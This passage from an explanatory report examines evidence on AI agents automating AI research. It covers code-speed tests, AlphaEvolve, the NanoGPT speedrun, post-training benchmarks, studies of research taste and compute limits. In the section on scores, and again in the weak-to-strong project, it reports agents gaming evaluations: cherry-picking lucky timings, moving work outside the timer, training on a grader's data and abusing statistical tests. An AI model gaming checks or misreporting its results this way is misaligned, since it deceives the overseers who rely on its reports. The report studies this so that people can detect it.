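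Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also sets out a plan for evaluators from several outside organisations to monitor key measures such as these, with about as much access as the company's own risk assessors. That would help because a company otherwise chooses which numbers to publish and how to define them. In *When AI Builds AI*, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology complain that evidence on the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

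The complaint applies to Google. Chan and colleagues report that AI generates 50% of its new code. This is lower than Anthropic's figure, but the two companies may count different things, and a share of code doesn't measure how often agents succeed or what researchers do with the time they save. Without such data, nobody outside Google can tell whether Google DeepMind automates less of its research than OpenAI and Anthropic or just publishes less about it.

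## Improving code and training recipes against a fixed score

The company records cover many kinds of work, and agents did best when they could tell whether something had worked. Some AI research tasks have a numerical score, such as how many seconds a program takes to run or how well a small model predicts text. An AI system can search for improvements on these tasks for hours or days without a person checking each one.

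A simple example is autoresearch, a project that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in 2026. An agent starts with a program that trains a small language model. As *AutoScientists* (2026) describes the task, every experiment is a five-minute training run on one chip. The agent repeats four steps:

1. Change the program, for instance by lowering the learning rate, which sets how far each training step adjusts the model.
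2. Train the model for five minutes.
3. Read the score, which measures how well the model predicts text that it did not train on.
4. Keep the change if the score improved, and discard it otherwise.

An agent can run nearly 100 such experiments in eight hours. If only 2% of its changes help, it will still find about two improvements on average in that time, with an 86% chance of finding at least one. It doesn't need to know why they work, and testing a bad idea takes only five minutes.

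This works only if measuring the score is fast, takes little compute and gives reliable results. If each run took a week, a 2% success rate would be useless. If the score varied between identical runs by more than a typical improvement, the agent would keep many changes that do nothing.

The first step still requires some knowledge, because random edits to a program nearly always break it. Older AutoML tools avoided this problem by adjusting only a fixed list of settings. A language model is trained on a great deal of code and many research papers, so it can rewrite any part of the program and usually produce something that runs.

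*AutoScientists* gave Karpathy's task to three teams of agents working in parallel, which found seven improvements. Most were small adjustments to existing parts, such as the order of a normalisation step, the starting values of some matrices and the final learning rate. One of the seven only recalibrated the starting program's score to allow for noise and did not improve the recipe.

### Anthropic's code-speed test

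Anthropic used a similar test on each new model for more than a year. The model has to speed up code that trains a small language model as much as possible, and the code must still pass the same correctness checks. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and that Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

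In June 2026, Anthropic discovered that the test had been running on several types of processor, which distorted the timings. It repeated the test on a single type, with about 30 attempts per model.

| Model | Average speedup in the repeated test |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 4.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 32.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 60.8 |
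| Claude Mythos 5 | 69.6 |

The correction raised most scores but hardly changed the trend. Opus 4.8 did worse than Opus 4.7 because it typically judged its result good enough after one round of follow-up optimisation and stopped. Its best attempts came close to those of Opus 4.7, so the difference was mostly due to stopping early. Anthropic kept the human threshold at 4 after changing the hardware, so the comparison with people is rough.

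Anthropic warns that the speedup depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, so a 52-fold speedup in this test does not mean that Claude can train a frontier model 52 times faster. A program that uses 1% of a processor's capacity could in principle run 100 times faster, but one that already uses half can only double its speed, unless someone finds a way to do less arithmetic. Engineers at the leading companies have been optimising their training code for years, so it probably has much less room for improvement than the test program. Frontier training also runs on thousands of chips that have to exchange data, a problem that doesn't arise in a small test on one machine.

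A 52-fold speedup also doesn't represent thirteen times as much work as a 4-fold one. Another of Anthropic's tests asks the model to speed up a kernel, a small program that does one core calculation on a chip. On this test, Anthropic equates a 4-fold speedup with one hour of expert work, a 200-fold speedup with eight hours and a 300-fold speedup with 40 hours. Going from 200 to 300 therefore takes four times as long as reaching 200. Mythos Preview's 399-fold speedup is impressive, but the multiple is a poor guide to how much labour it would save.

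By September 2026, recent models had passed the highest human benchmarks on many of these tests, and Anthropic didn't run the tests for Mythos 5.1. Yet Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model reports no sustained doubling of the pace of research that the company could attribute to AI, so beating experts at scored research tasks was evidently not enough to double the overall pace.

### AlphaEvolve

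Google DeepMind has applied the same kind of search to software that Google uses, through AlphaEvolve, an agent for designing algorithms that it announced in May 2025. People supply a starting program and code to score it, and Google's Gemini models propose changes. AlphaEvolve runs and scores each new version, then uses an evolutionary algorithm to choose which versions to combine and change next.

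Keeping many versions has an advantage over keeping only the best one. A new design is often slower at first than an old, tuned one, so a search that keeps only the fastest program would drop the new design before anyone had tuned it.

Google DeepMind (2025) recommended AlphaEvolve for fields where progress can be "clearly and systematically measured", and Google first used it on problems of that kind. According to Google Cloud, AlphaEvolve found a better way to schedule jobs in data centres, which recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources on average. It also made an important Gemini kernel 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

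The 23% kernel speedup shortened training by only 1% because, by Amdahl's law, the overall gain is limited by the share of training time the kernel used. If the kernel ran at 1.23 times its old speed, it must have taken up about 5% of training time before. Even eliminating that time would have shortened training by only about 5%. On a three-month training run, a 1% saving is less than a day.

Unlike an agent that saves a researcher's time, such savings free up chips, which a company can use for more experiments or a larger model. The gain lasts as long as the code stays in use, but it takes many small savings to matter. Fifty separate savings of 1% would shorten training by about 40%.

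Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports the system's results a year later. Google now regularly uses AlphaEvolve to help design its AI chips, and has built one of AlphaEvolve's circuit designs into the next generation. AlphaEvolve took two days to find better rules for what a computer should keep in its fast memory, work that had previously taken people months. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models while improving the model's quality.

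Klarna's gain was much larger than Google's 1%, probably because its training code had more room for improvement. Google sells AlphaEvolve to businesses and chose which successes to publish. It doesn't report how many searches found nothing or how long people spent writing the scoring code. Writing that code could take up much of the total time when the search itself takes two days.

### How much needed a deep idea

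The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed error on unseen text as fast as possible, using eight H100 chips. The model has 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

Every record comes with its code, so readers can see what kind of idea produced the record. A METR researcher classified the records with help from Claude Code, and METR published the classification in April 2026.

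| Depth | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow | Adjusting a setting, or simply using a library | Upgrading to a newer version of the programming library PyTorch |
| Moderate | An adaptation that takes expertise | Increasing the batch size in three stages during training |
| Deep | A new idea, or an unobvious use of an idea from elsewhere | Giving each pair of neighbouring words its own signal in every layer |
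| Breakthrough | New research that others widely adopt | Muon, a new rule for adjusting the model's weights |

Shallow and moderate changes together made training about 21 times faster. Speedups multiply, so the deep ideas and breakthroughs contributed the remaining factor of about 1.5. Without them, the record would be around 2.1 minutes instead of 1.43. This estimate is rough because the best settings for one method may be wrong for another, and some of the tuning would have been different without Muon.

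Most of the speedup therefore came from work that doesn't seem to need a brilliant researcher. However, a shallow change can depend on deep work by others. One record improved the time by 30% by switching to FlexAttention, a sophisticated library that PyTorch's developers had just released. METR also sorted the records by the source of their ideas. Techniques imported directly from papers or libraries gave a 6.7-fold speedup, compared with 3-fold for adaptations of existing work and 1.6-fold for ideas invented in the speedrun.

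An agent that could only borrow and tune might have achieved most of this, but only if other people kept inventing things to borrow. Contestants needed more of their own ideas as they caught up with published research. Only one of the first 20 records was based on an invention, compared with a third of the later ones. The leading companies are probably closer to that later stage, because they have already adopted most published ideas.

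The speedrun's best idea, Muon, also affected AI research much more than the seconds it saved in the contest suggest. Developers later used it to train much larger models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

Four of the 77 records credit an AI system alongside a person, and METR rated none of them as deep. *Aster* (2026) describes one, in which the Aster agent cut the time from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds in eight iterations, mostly by improving the kernels' memory use and removing repeated calculations. Two earlier AI contributions had improved the record by 1.3% and 0.9%. The fourth system, Station, found that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months.

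METR thinks that these four records look much like recent human ones, and that four are too few to show whether agents have shallower ideas. Nobody has published how many failed attempts came before the records, how much computing power they used, or how closely people directed the agents.

### Running agents for longer

Early agents made quick progress on scored tasks and then stalled. *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024) compared them with human experts on seven research engineering tasks. Given two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours spread over several attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the best agent. The agents could produce and test solutions more than ten times faster than people, but most of their solutions scored close to zero. The study used o1-preview and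 Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now two years old.

METR explains this pattern by comparing an agent to someone picking apples who can reach only the low branches. The agent finds the easy improvements quickly, but more time on the same problem yields little. Running an agent twice may not produce twice the improvement, because both runs find the same things.

In July 2026, METR (2026) proposed measuring how soon this happens by the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a human researcher achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more only on smaller budgets. METR estimated the cost of human work from interviews with two prolific speedrun contributors, who needed about 16 hours for each 1% improvement, or $2,400 at $150 an hour.

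METR then spent more than $10,000 running agents that started from a March 2026 record. The horizons it found ranged from $0 to $3,000. At the human rate, $3,000 buys an improvement of about 1.2%, so even the best agent stopped being good value after roughly that much progress. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made modest but genuine improvements. METR concluded that agents working alone did not have a dramatic effect on this problem, though people working with agents might do much better than either could alone.

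An experiment the following month suggests that newer models don't stall as early. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* covers 153 runs with 18 models on another track of the speedrun. The goal there is to reach the target error in as few training steps as possible, mainly by changing how the model's weights are adjusted. The agents had no internet access and started from an ordinary tuned program that needed 3,290 steps, compared with the human record of 2,600.

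| Model | Steps after one day | Best result | Days run | Share of the gap to the human record closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 | 54% |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 | 8% |

Fable 5 closed 41% of the gap in one day and later doubled that. METR's two best models in July, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, did much worse than Fable 5 here, so METR's estimate of the horizon is probably already out of date. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and continued only the most promising one. But Fable 5 and Opus 5 were also ahead when every model had the same time or the same number of experiments.

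Catching up is easier than setting a record, though. None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method, and the changes that worked all resembled published ones. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which agents did beat the human record. Codex and Claude Code did about 10,000 runs in two weeks, using about 14,000 chip-hours, and lowered the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930, a 2% improvement. By August, people had lowered it to 2,600.

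The August runs also show that understanding still matters when the score is clear. Almost all the models found the same good ideas, but the weaker ones often discarded them. Some gave up on an idea after a single unlucky run, and Grok 4.5 twice rejected a useful technique because of bugs in its own code. The stronger models repeated borderline tests and retried failed ideas after the recipe had changed. When Fable 5 ran out of single changes that helped, it began testing pairs of changes that each made the result worse alone but improved it together. An agent that strictly followed the four steps above would have discarded both changes.

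### Training a model for a benchmark

Post-training turns a base model, which has only learned to predict text, into a useful assistant. *PostTrainBench* tests whether agents can do this alone. An agent gets a small base model, one H100 chip and ten hours to raise the model's score on a particular benchmark, such as a set of competition mathematics problems. The agent can search the web, choose the training data and use any method.

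The models that the best agent trained averaged 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the developers' own post-trained versions. Agents sometimes did better than the developers on narrow tasks. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma 3 4B to score 89% on calling software functions correctly, while Google's own version scored 67%. But Google had to make a model that was good at many things, whereas the agent only had to improve that one score.

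These agents used models such as Claude Opus 4.6, so the averages probably understate what current agents can do. *Athanor* (October 2026) describes a system in which frontier agents carry out post-training from start to finish on public data, for about $12,000 in chip time and model use. The paper predicts that agents will be able to post-train a model for anyone who has enough chips and tokens and can score the desired behaviour automatically. Automatic scoring is easy for function calling but much harder for good advice, because any such score is only a proxy for what people want.

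### When a better score is not a better method

Sometimes a score improves through luck. If timings vary with a standard deviation of 1%, the fastest of 160 identical runs will on average be about 2.7% faster than a typical run. Anthropic found Mythos Preview exploiting this. After finishing an optimisation task, the model ran about 160 more experiments, most of which repeated the same code to get a lucky measurement. It recorded a time of 7.473 microseconds as a new best, although the stable median in its own notes was about 7.58. The difference is 1.4%, about as large as the AI-credited improvements in the NanoGPT speedrun.

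METR also found that its agents' running totals overstated their progress, and that the apparent improvements by GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 disappeared when it tested the final programs again. Prime Intellect guarded against luck by requiring eight runs with fixed random seeds. Their average had to beat the target by a margin that chance would produce about one time in a thousand. Even so, if an agent tested a thousand worthless changes this way, about one would pass on average.

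Agents can also cheat. In Anthropic's code-speed test, Mythos Preview found a function that ran outside the timed part of the program and moved the calculation there, so the timer measured little more than looking up the answer. In a forecasting test, it found the data the grader used and trained its model on that data. Anthropic excluded such attempts from its scores and had people check the best results.

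Searching makes this problem worse, because an agent that tries hundreds of changes and keeps whatever raises the score will find weaknesses in the scoring as well as improvements to the program. Preventing this takes human work. Prime Intellect wrote its rules after agents in earlier runs had abused the statistical test, and then found no cheating in hundreds of automated checks. Maintainers may also reject real improvements. METR estimated that the speedrun's maintainer would accept only about 70% of the changes made by the best models it tested.

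An improvement that works on a small model can fail on a large one. METR warns that many tricks from the speedrun probably won't carry over to models with 100 billion parameters or more. In an Anthropic safety project, a method that agents had developed on small models did not transfer cleanly to production-scale ones.

The opposite error, discarding a change that would help at large scale, is harder to notice. METR cites research by Gundlach and colleagues finding that the largest efficiency gains come from innovations whose benefits grow with scale. Suppose one change makes training 2% more efficient at any size, while another makes it 1% less efficient on a small model and 20% more efficient on a large one. An agent that tests only small models will keep the first and discard the second. Testing at full size would avoid the mistake but would cost far too much to do for every idea.

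OpenAI's agents had a low success rate on inference code, which suggests that even a task that seems to suit this method may be hard in practice. They probably struggled because those tasks involved a large existing system with requirements that no test covers. In the speedrun, by contrast, an agent works on a small program and can fail hundreds of times, as long as its best attempt is good.

Other research goals have no agreed score. METR tested Mythos 5.1 before its release in September and found it particularly strong on a low-budget version of the speedrun. It did markedly better than Fable 5, though Anthropic may have trained it on similar tasks. It was still below expert level at open-ended research and conceptual reasoning. METR tentatively thinks that a significant part of AI R&D has sparser and more expensive feedback than tests like the speedrun, and suspects that skill at the scored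 tasks is not enough for a drastic acceleration.

The skill's value also depends on what share of research work has a usable score, which nobody has measured well. If scored tasks took 15% of researchers' time and AI did all of them instantly, research would go about 1.18 times faster. Faster code would also free up chips, which would add to the speedup. A laboratory could gain more by turning other problems into scored ones, but it would first need a score that reflects what it wants and is hard to game.

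## Choosing experiments and judging their results

In the speedrun and the other scored tasks, people chose the problem and the measure of success before an agent began. Much of AI research starts without either and depends on research judgement, which has several parts. In the sparse attention project they would look like this:

- Picking a problem means deciding that cheaper attention deserves months of work when better training data might matter more.
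- Predicting results means guessing which of five sparse designs will do best before training any of them.
- Interpreting results means working out why a design does well on short texts and badly on long ones.
- Spotting false results means suspecting that a very good score comes from a bug, leaked test questions or luck.
- Abandoning dead ends means knowing whether to stop after the third failed design or try a fourth.

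A system could be good at some of these and poor at others. Researchers have studied prediction the most, because they can check a prediction by running the experiment.

### How much a better hit rate saves

Suppose a team has enough chips for 100 experiments a month. If 5% of its ideas work, it finds five improvements. If it chooses better and 10% work, it finds ten, as many as it would have found with twice the chips and its old judgement. To have a 90% chance of at least one success, it needs 45 experiments if 5% of its ideas work and 22 if 10% do.

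Language models produce ideas very cheaply, so a team can generate far more than it can test and run only the most promising. Suppose one idea in ten works, and a judge, human or AI, compares the ideas two at a time in a knockout. If each idea in a round works with probability *h*, and the judge picks the working idea over a useless one with probability *q*, the winner works with probability

*h*² + 2*h*(1 − *h*)*q*

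The table shows how many experiments the team then needs per success, on average.

| Judge's accuracy *q* | Best of 2 ideas | Best of 4 | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 60% | 8.5 | 7.2 | 5.3 |
| 77% | 6.7 | 4.6 | 2.4 |
| 100% | 5.3 | 2.9 | 1.2 |

Even a judge who is right 60% of the time nearly halves the number of experiments needed when there are 16 ideas to choose from. Real savings would be smaller, because the formula assumes that the judge's mistakes are independent. A judge who favors complicated ideas would make the same mistake in every round.

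### Predicting which idea will work

Language models can learn to make these comparisons from past papers. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could tell which of two competing methods from conference papers had won on most of the benchmarks. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs of methods and gave it a tool for finding related papers. The model picked the winner in 77% of 1,585 newer pairs. Without the fine-tuning, it was right only about half the time.

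The researchers also gave 45 of the pairs to specialists in language processing, five for each pair. The specialists' majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%) and the AI system on 29 (64.4%). That is too few pairs to show how large the AI's advantage is, but the specialists did no better than guessing. Their individual votes matched the majority 75% of the time, only slightly more than the 69% expected if all five had guessed at random. The specialists spent about nine minutes on each prediction, so a researcher who has worked on a problem for months may do better.

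*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) introduces a larger set of 11,488 pairs built from public leaderboards. A small, 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on most of these pairs was right on 77.1% of the rest, while GPT-5 was right on 61.1%. Training on this one task evidently mattered more than general ability, which supports the view that prediction can be a narrow skill.

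Both tests were probably easier than the choice a laboratory faces, because Mule and colleagues left out pairs with very similar scores, and both sets consist mainly of methods that somebody thought worth publishing. When Wen and colleagues tried their system on 35 unpublished ideas, its accuracy was 63.6%. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) describes a model that learned to choose between papers from signals such as citations. This is a different skill from predicting which method works better, because a paper can attract citations for its dataset or a provocative claim even if its method works badly.

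In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) measured how much computing time a language model can save by choosing which experiments to run. The original agent writes a new solution to a machine-learning task, runs it, and builds on the best solution so far. The modified agent writes 15 candidates at each step and runs only the one that a language model picks through a knockout tournament. Over 20 tasks, the modified agent needed about 15 hours to match what the original achieved in 24, making it about 1.6 times faster.

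| How the agent chose among candidates | Average score after 24 hours |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.684 |
| By comparing plans and code | 0.711 |
| By also running small pilot experiments | 0.729 |
| By running every candidate, with the extra time not counted | 0.748 |

A score of 1 means matching the best published result. The pilot experiments slowed the agent down at first but helped later. With them, the agent got about 70% of the benefit of always knowing which candidate would score best. Foster and colleagues asked for comparisons because the models were unreliable at forecasting the score itself.

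### Planning a series of experiments

A researcher usually runs many experiments and lets each result influence the next. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests this skill separately from coding. The model under test proposes an experiment in words, and a second model, the same for everyone, writes the code, runs it and reports the results. The eight tasks cover subjects such as selecting training data, and each attempt gets 40 hours on one H100 chip. The 24 human experts worked with the same coding model but could not use AI to design or interpret experiments.

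Jaffe and Sherburn express the result as a compute multiplier. If the best expert on a task needs 40 chip-hours to reach a certain score and a model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average, 2.3, with a confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary. The multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

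This is strong evidence that models can plan experiments well when they get a quick and accurate score. To find out how much the score helped, Jaffe and Sherburn hid it on four of the tasks. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance. The comparison also puts the models at a disadvantage, because the experts had seen their own scores. But most research has no ready-made score, so the lower figures may be more relevant to it.

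The models were worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from noise. The strongest experts began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single gain smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. It also tended to put several training runs into one experiment and seldom gave up on an idea partway through unless there was a bug. Its multiplier was still about 1.7, so these habits did limited harm where a wrong conclusion wasted only a few chip-hours. Instructions may also matter, since the stronger models did repeat borderline tests in Prime Intellect's speedrun, where the rules required repeated runs.

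Jaffe and Sherburn checked 540 of the models' final submissions and found no component that was new to the literature. The experts didn't invent anything either. Of their submissions, 72% combined published components, 20% followed a known recipe and 8% altered a component. So a lack of inventiveness did not disadvantage the models here, though it might in a project lasting a year.

A model that could predict results accurately enough could skip many experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and the earlier results in the same attempt. Random variation between runs limits how accurate any prediction can be. The best models have closed about half the gap between that limit and the accuracy of simply predicting that each score will equal the previous one.

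### Picking the problem

*TasteVal* supplies the problem, so it can't show whether a model would choose a good one. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) let six models choose their own. Each model read seven recent papers on language processing. For each paper, it proposed five small experiments, forecast whether each result would pass a threshold the model had set, and ranked the five. Other agents then tried to run all 415 experiments.

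AI auditors judged 194 of the experiments to be sound, valuable and new. Only 73 of these went beyond the original paper in a way most researchers would not think of. About two thirds of all the experiments built on the paper, a quarter checked one of its claims, and 5% opened a new direction.

The models were worse at ranking their proposals than at producing them. Their first choice was the auditors' favourite 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick. But they often wrote down the most obvious experiment first and then ranked it first, and Kanke found no evidence that their ranking was better than taking the first experiment on the list. Reading the code and searching the literature did not measurably improve the models' forecasts, since a fresh copy that saw only the paper and the proposals did about as well. Kanke had no human comparison and relied on AI for every judgement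 of quality, so people might have preferred different experiments.

Foster and colleagues' agent did benefit from ranking, probably because its task was fixed and it had the scores of earlier solutions. A model choosing a research question has much less information.

When a research proposal concerns a distant goal, even carrying it out may not show whether it was a good choice. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) therefore compared models' preferences with those of experienced AI safety researchers. On 92 pairs of safety research proposals, Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another researcher. Most models did little better than chance.

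Agreement among the researchers themselves was only 53% before they discussed the proposals. Baig and colleagues reached 77% by keeping only confident judgements made after discussion, on pairs with clearly different scores. The test therefore covers the easier cases, and agreement does not prove that the researchers were right. The specialists in language processing might also have seemed like good judges if nobody had known the results.

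Companies seem to have kept this part of research for people. According to Kanke, METR assessed four leading developers and saw no sign that any of them left its research agenda or budget decisions to agents.

### Choosing the next step

Most decisions in a project are smaller, such as what to check next after a strange result. Anthropic tested models on these decisions using real sessions from January to March 2026, in which its researchers and Claude investigated open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It selected 129 moments when the researcher had taken an unhelpful direction and later corrected it. Anthropic gave models only the work up to that moment and had them suggest a next step. A separate Claude, with access to how the session ended, judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better.

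The judge preferred the suggestion of Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, 51% of the time. It preferred the suggestion of Mythos Preview, the best model in April 2026, 64% of the time.

These percentages don't mean that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had gone wrong. If a researcher has five possible next steps and takes the worst, a model that picks one of the five at random will do better 80% of the time. When Anthropic ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next step had been strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

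The two results can be combined. Suppose a fifth of a researcher's steps are poor and the rest are strong. If the judge prefers the model's step to 64% of the poor steps and 20% of the strong ones, it prefers the model's step about 29% of the time overall. The model would win half of all comparisons only if about two thirds of the researcher's steps were poor.

Another weakness is that the judge was Claude, which may prefer suggestions based on reasoning like its own, even when they are no better. The 127 strong moments show that it doesn't always favor Claude, but a smaller bias could remain. Nobody carried out the models' suggestions, so the judge also had to guess what the results would have been.

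Both models were tested on the same 129 moments, so the rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either figure alone. Each percentage has a margin of error of about 8 or 9 points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain. A model that is usually worse than the researcher could still help as a second opinion, if the researcher can recognise when its suggestion is better.

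### Agents on an open research problem

Anthropic has also let agents run a whole project, on whether a weak model can teach a stronger one. This stands in for the future problem of people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a small language model as the teacher and one about eight times its size as the student. The teacher labelled which answer was better in pairs of chatbot answers, with many mistakes, and the student had to learn from those labels.

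The measure of success was the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

(student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (score with correct labels − teacher's score)

For example, if the teacher scores 60% and the student would score 80% with correct labels, a student that scores 75% has recovered three quarters of the gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work and recovered 23%. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working in parallel and sharing their findings, recovered 97% in five days. The copies came up with their own hypotheses, designed the experiments and decided what to try next. Their work took 800 hours of agent time in total and cost about $18,000 in computing and model use.

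People had made some of the most important decisions beforehand. They built the score and chose the problem, which Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) acknowledges was unusually well suited to automation. They also gave each agent a different starting direction, which was short and deliberately vague. With these directions, the agents recovered more than four times as much of the gap as the two people had. Without them, the agents quickly settled on similar ideas and recovered almost three times as much as the two people.

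The comparison with people is uneven, because the two researchers were tuning existing methods and the agents could submit unlimited attempts for scoring. The agents also tried to game the score in ways nobody had foreseen, and people had to find and disqualify those attempts.

The agents' best method also worked on two new kinds of data, recovering 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding. Their second-best method worked in mathematics but made coding performance worse. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the score rose by half a point, which was within the noise. The researchers suspect they hadn't adapted the method well, and they also think agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they work with.

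Agents later did better on a production-scale model when they could experiment on it directly. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery, measured by public benchmarks. In one test, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in 60 hours and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The failure in April therefore did not reflect a general limit on what agents can do at that scale.

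The agents mostly used familiar methods. On flattery, 98% of the methods they proposed used the same published technique. The agents seem to have succeeded by improving a known approach through many rounds of testing. Anthropic also asked 28 human safety researchers for methods. The agents' methods scored higher, but the researchers had at most eight hours and could not revise theirs after seeing results.

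### Whether many attempts can replace judgement

After the April project, Anthropic suggested that having many ideas might make up for a lack of taste. The full report goes further, calling it "debatable whether we need taste or just diversity". *When AI builds itself* argues more broadly that ideas as important as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, which agents do well. Even if Claude never develops good judgement, it says, a few people choosing directions could keep a very large number of agents busy.

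Iyer takes the opposite view in *Does AI speed up research?*, arguing that judgement is the main limit on how much AI can speed up research. The best researchers have far better judgement than average ones, so doubling the number of researchers does not double the number of discoveries. Agents may simply use up the easy improvements faster. Iyer also doubts that developers can train models to have good judgement, because a model can't replay the history of a field to find out which questions were worth asking.

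The prediction studies weaken that last point, since models did learn from past papers which methods tend to perform better. But a model that can choose between two methods may not be able to choose a research question, and *rTaste* and *TASTE* provide much less encouraging evidence about that ability.

How far trial and error can replace judgement depends mainly on the cost of each test. If a test costs $20 and 2% of ideas work, each success costs $1,000 on average, and a researcher whose judgement raises the success rate to 10% saves $800 per success. If each test is a training run costing $1 million, the same researcher saves $40 million per success. Trial and error is therefore a sensible way to tune a small program, but it is far too expensive for choosing a flagship model's design.

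Brute force also produces more false results. Suppose a team tests 1,000 ideas with an experiment that detects 80% of the ideas that work but passes 5% of those that don't. If few of the ideas work, close to 50 that don't will pass.

| | If 2% of ideas work | If 20% of ideas work |
|---|---|---|
| Working ideas that pass | 16 | 160 |
| Useless ideas that pass | 49 | 40 |
| Share of apparent successes that are false | 75% | 20% |

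Repeating each of the 65 apparent successes in the first case once would bring the false share down to about 16%. So a small number of repeats can correct most errors due to chance. They can't correct a bug or leaked test data, because the repeat would have the same fault, so somebody still has to notice it.

Anthropic is probably right that a lot of progress needs no brilliant idea, and the NanoGPT speedrun supports this. But Anthropic's own project also relied on people to choose the problem, the score and the starting directions, and more attempts will not help if nobody has chosen a useful problem.

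### Reviewing what agents produce

Reading and checking agents' work is becoming a larger part of a researcher's job. Human review already limits how fast Anthropic can use the code Claude writes, and the same problem arises with experiments. Suppose a team tests 1,000 ideas and takes an hour to review each apparent success. If 2% of the ideas work, the team spends about four hours of review on each real improvement, compared with an hour and a quarter if 20% work. Choosing better experiments therefore saves researchers' time as well as computing power.

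Some checks are easy to automate. In *rTaste*, Kanke deleted the results that came with each agent's code and reran the evaluation on a different machine. This catches made-up or miscopied numbers but not mistakes in the code, because the rerun repeats them. Kanke used AI auditors to look for such mistakes, and they judged unsound 18% of the experiments that Opus 5.5 ran, compared with 3% for GPT-6.1 Sol.

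Kanke cites a study by Ho and colleagues in which language models that judged the soundness of research proposals were strongly biased towards approval. A lenient reviewer is least useful when most ideas are bad, which is when a team most needs help with review.

Academic publishing has a similar problem. Iyer reports that peer review now takes more than 100 days on average, and that AI is making papers easier to write while the number of reviewers grows much more slowly. This affects AI companies less because they can use results internally without waiting for journals, but they also have a limited number of people who can tell whether a surprising result is right.

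So far, people can usually check an agent's idea in much less time than they would need to come up with it. Wen, Qiu and colleagues found this when understanding and verifying their agents' methods. They expect checking to get harder if agents learn only to raise a score, because nothing would favour methods that people can follow. One remedy they suggest is training agents to make their work easy to understand, which might reduce performance but would save reviewers' time.

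## Whether computing power for experiments limits the speedup

A team with good judgement and thousands of agents still has to run the experiments it chooses. If its chips are already busy, more good ideas only make the queue longer. Premise 5 says that this does not rule out a large speedup. The argument against it runs:

1. Better methods need testing, because nobody can reliably work out in advance what will improve a model.
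2. Informative tests need a lot of compute.
3. Compute grows slowly compared with AI labour, which a company can multiply by running more copies.

If all three are true, extra research labour soon stops helping, whether people or AI systems supply it. Each has its own objections.

| Claim | Objections | Limits of the objections |
|---|---|---|
| Better methods need testing | Theory and prediction can replace some tests | Predictions are still far from perfect |
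| Informative tests need a lot of compute | Researchers can run smaller tests, design them better, avoid bugs and stop failures early | Some methods only work on large models, and a team can cut waste only once |
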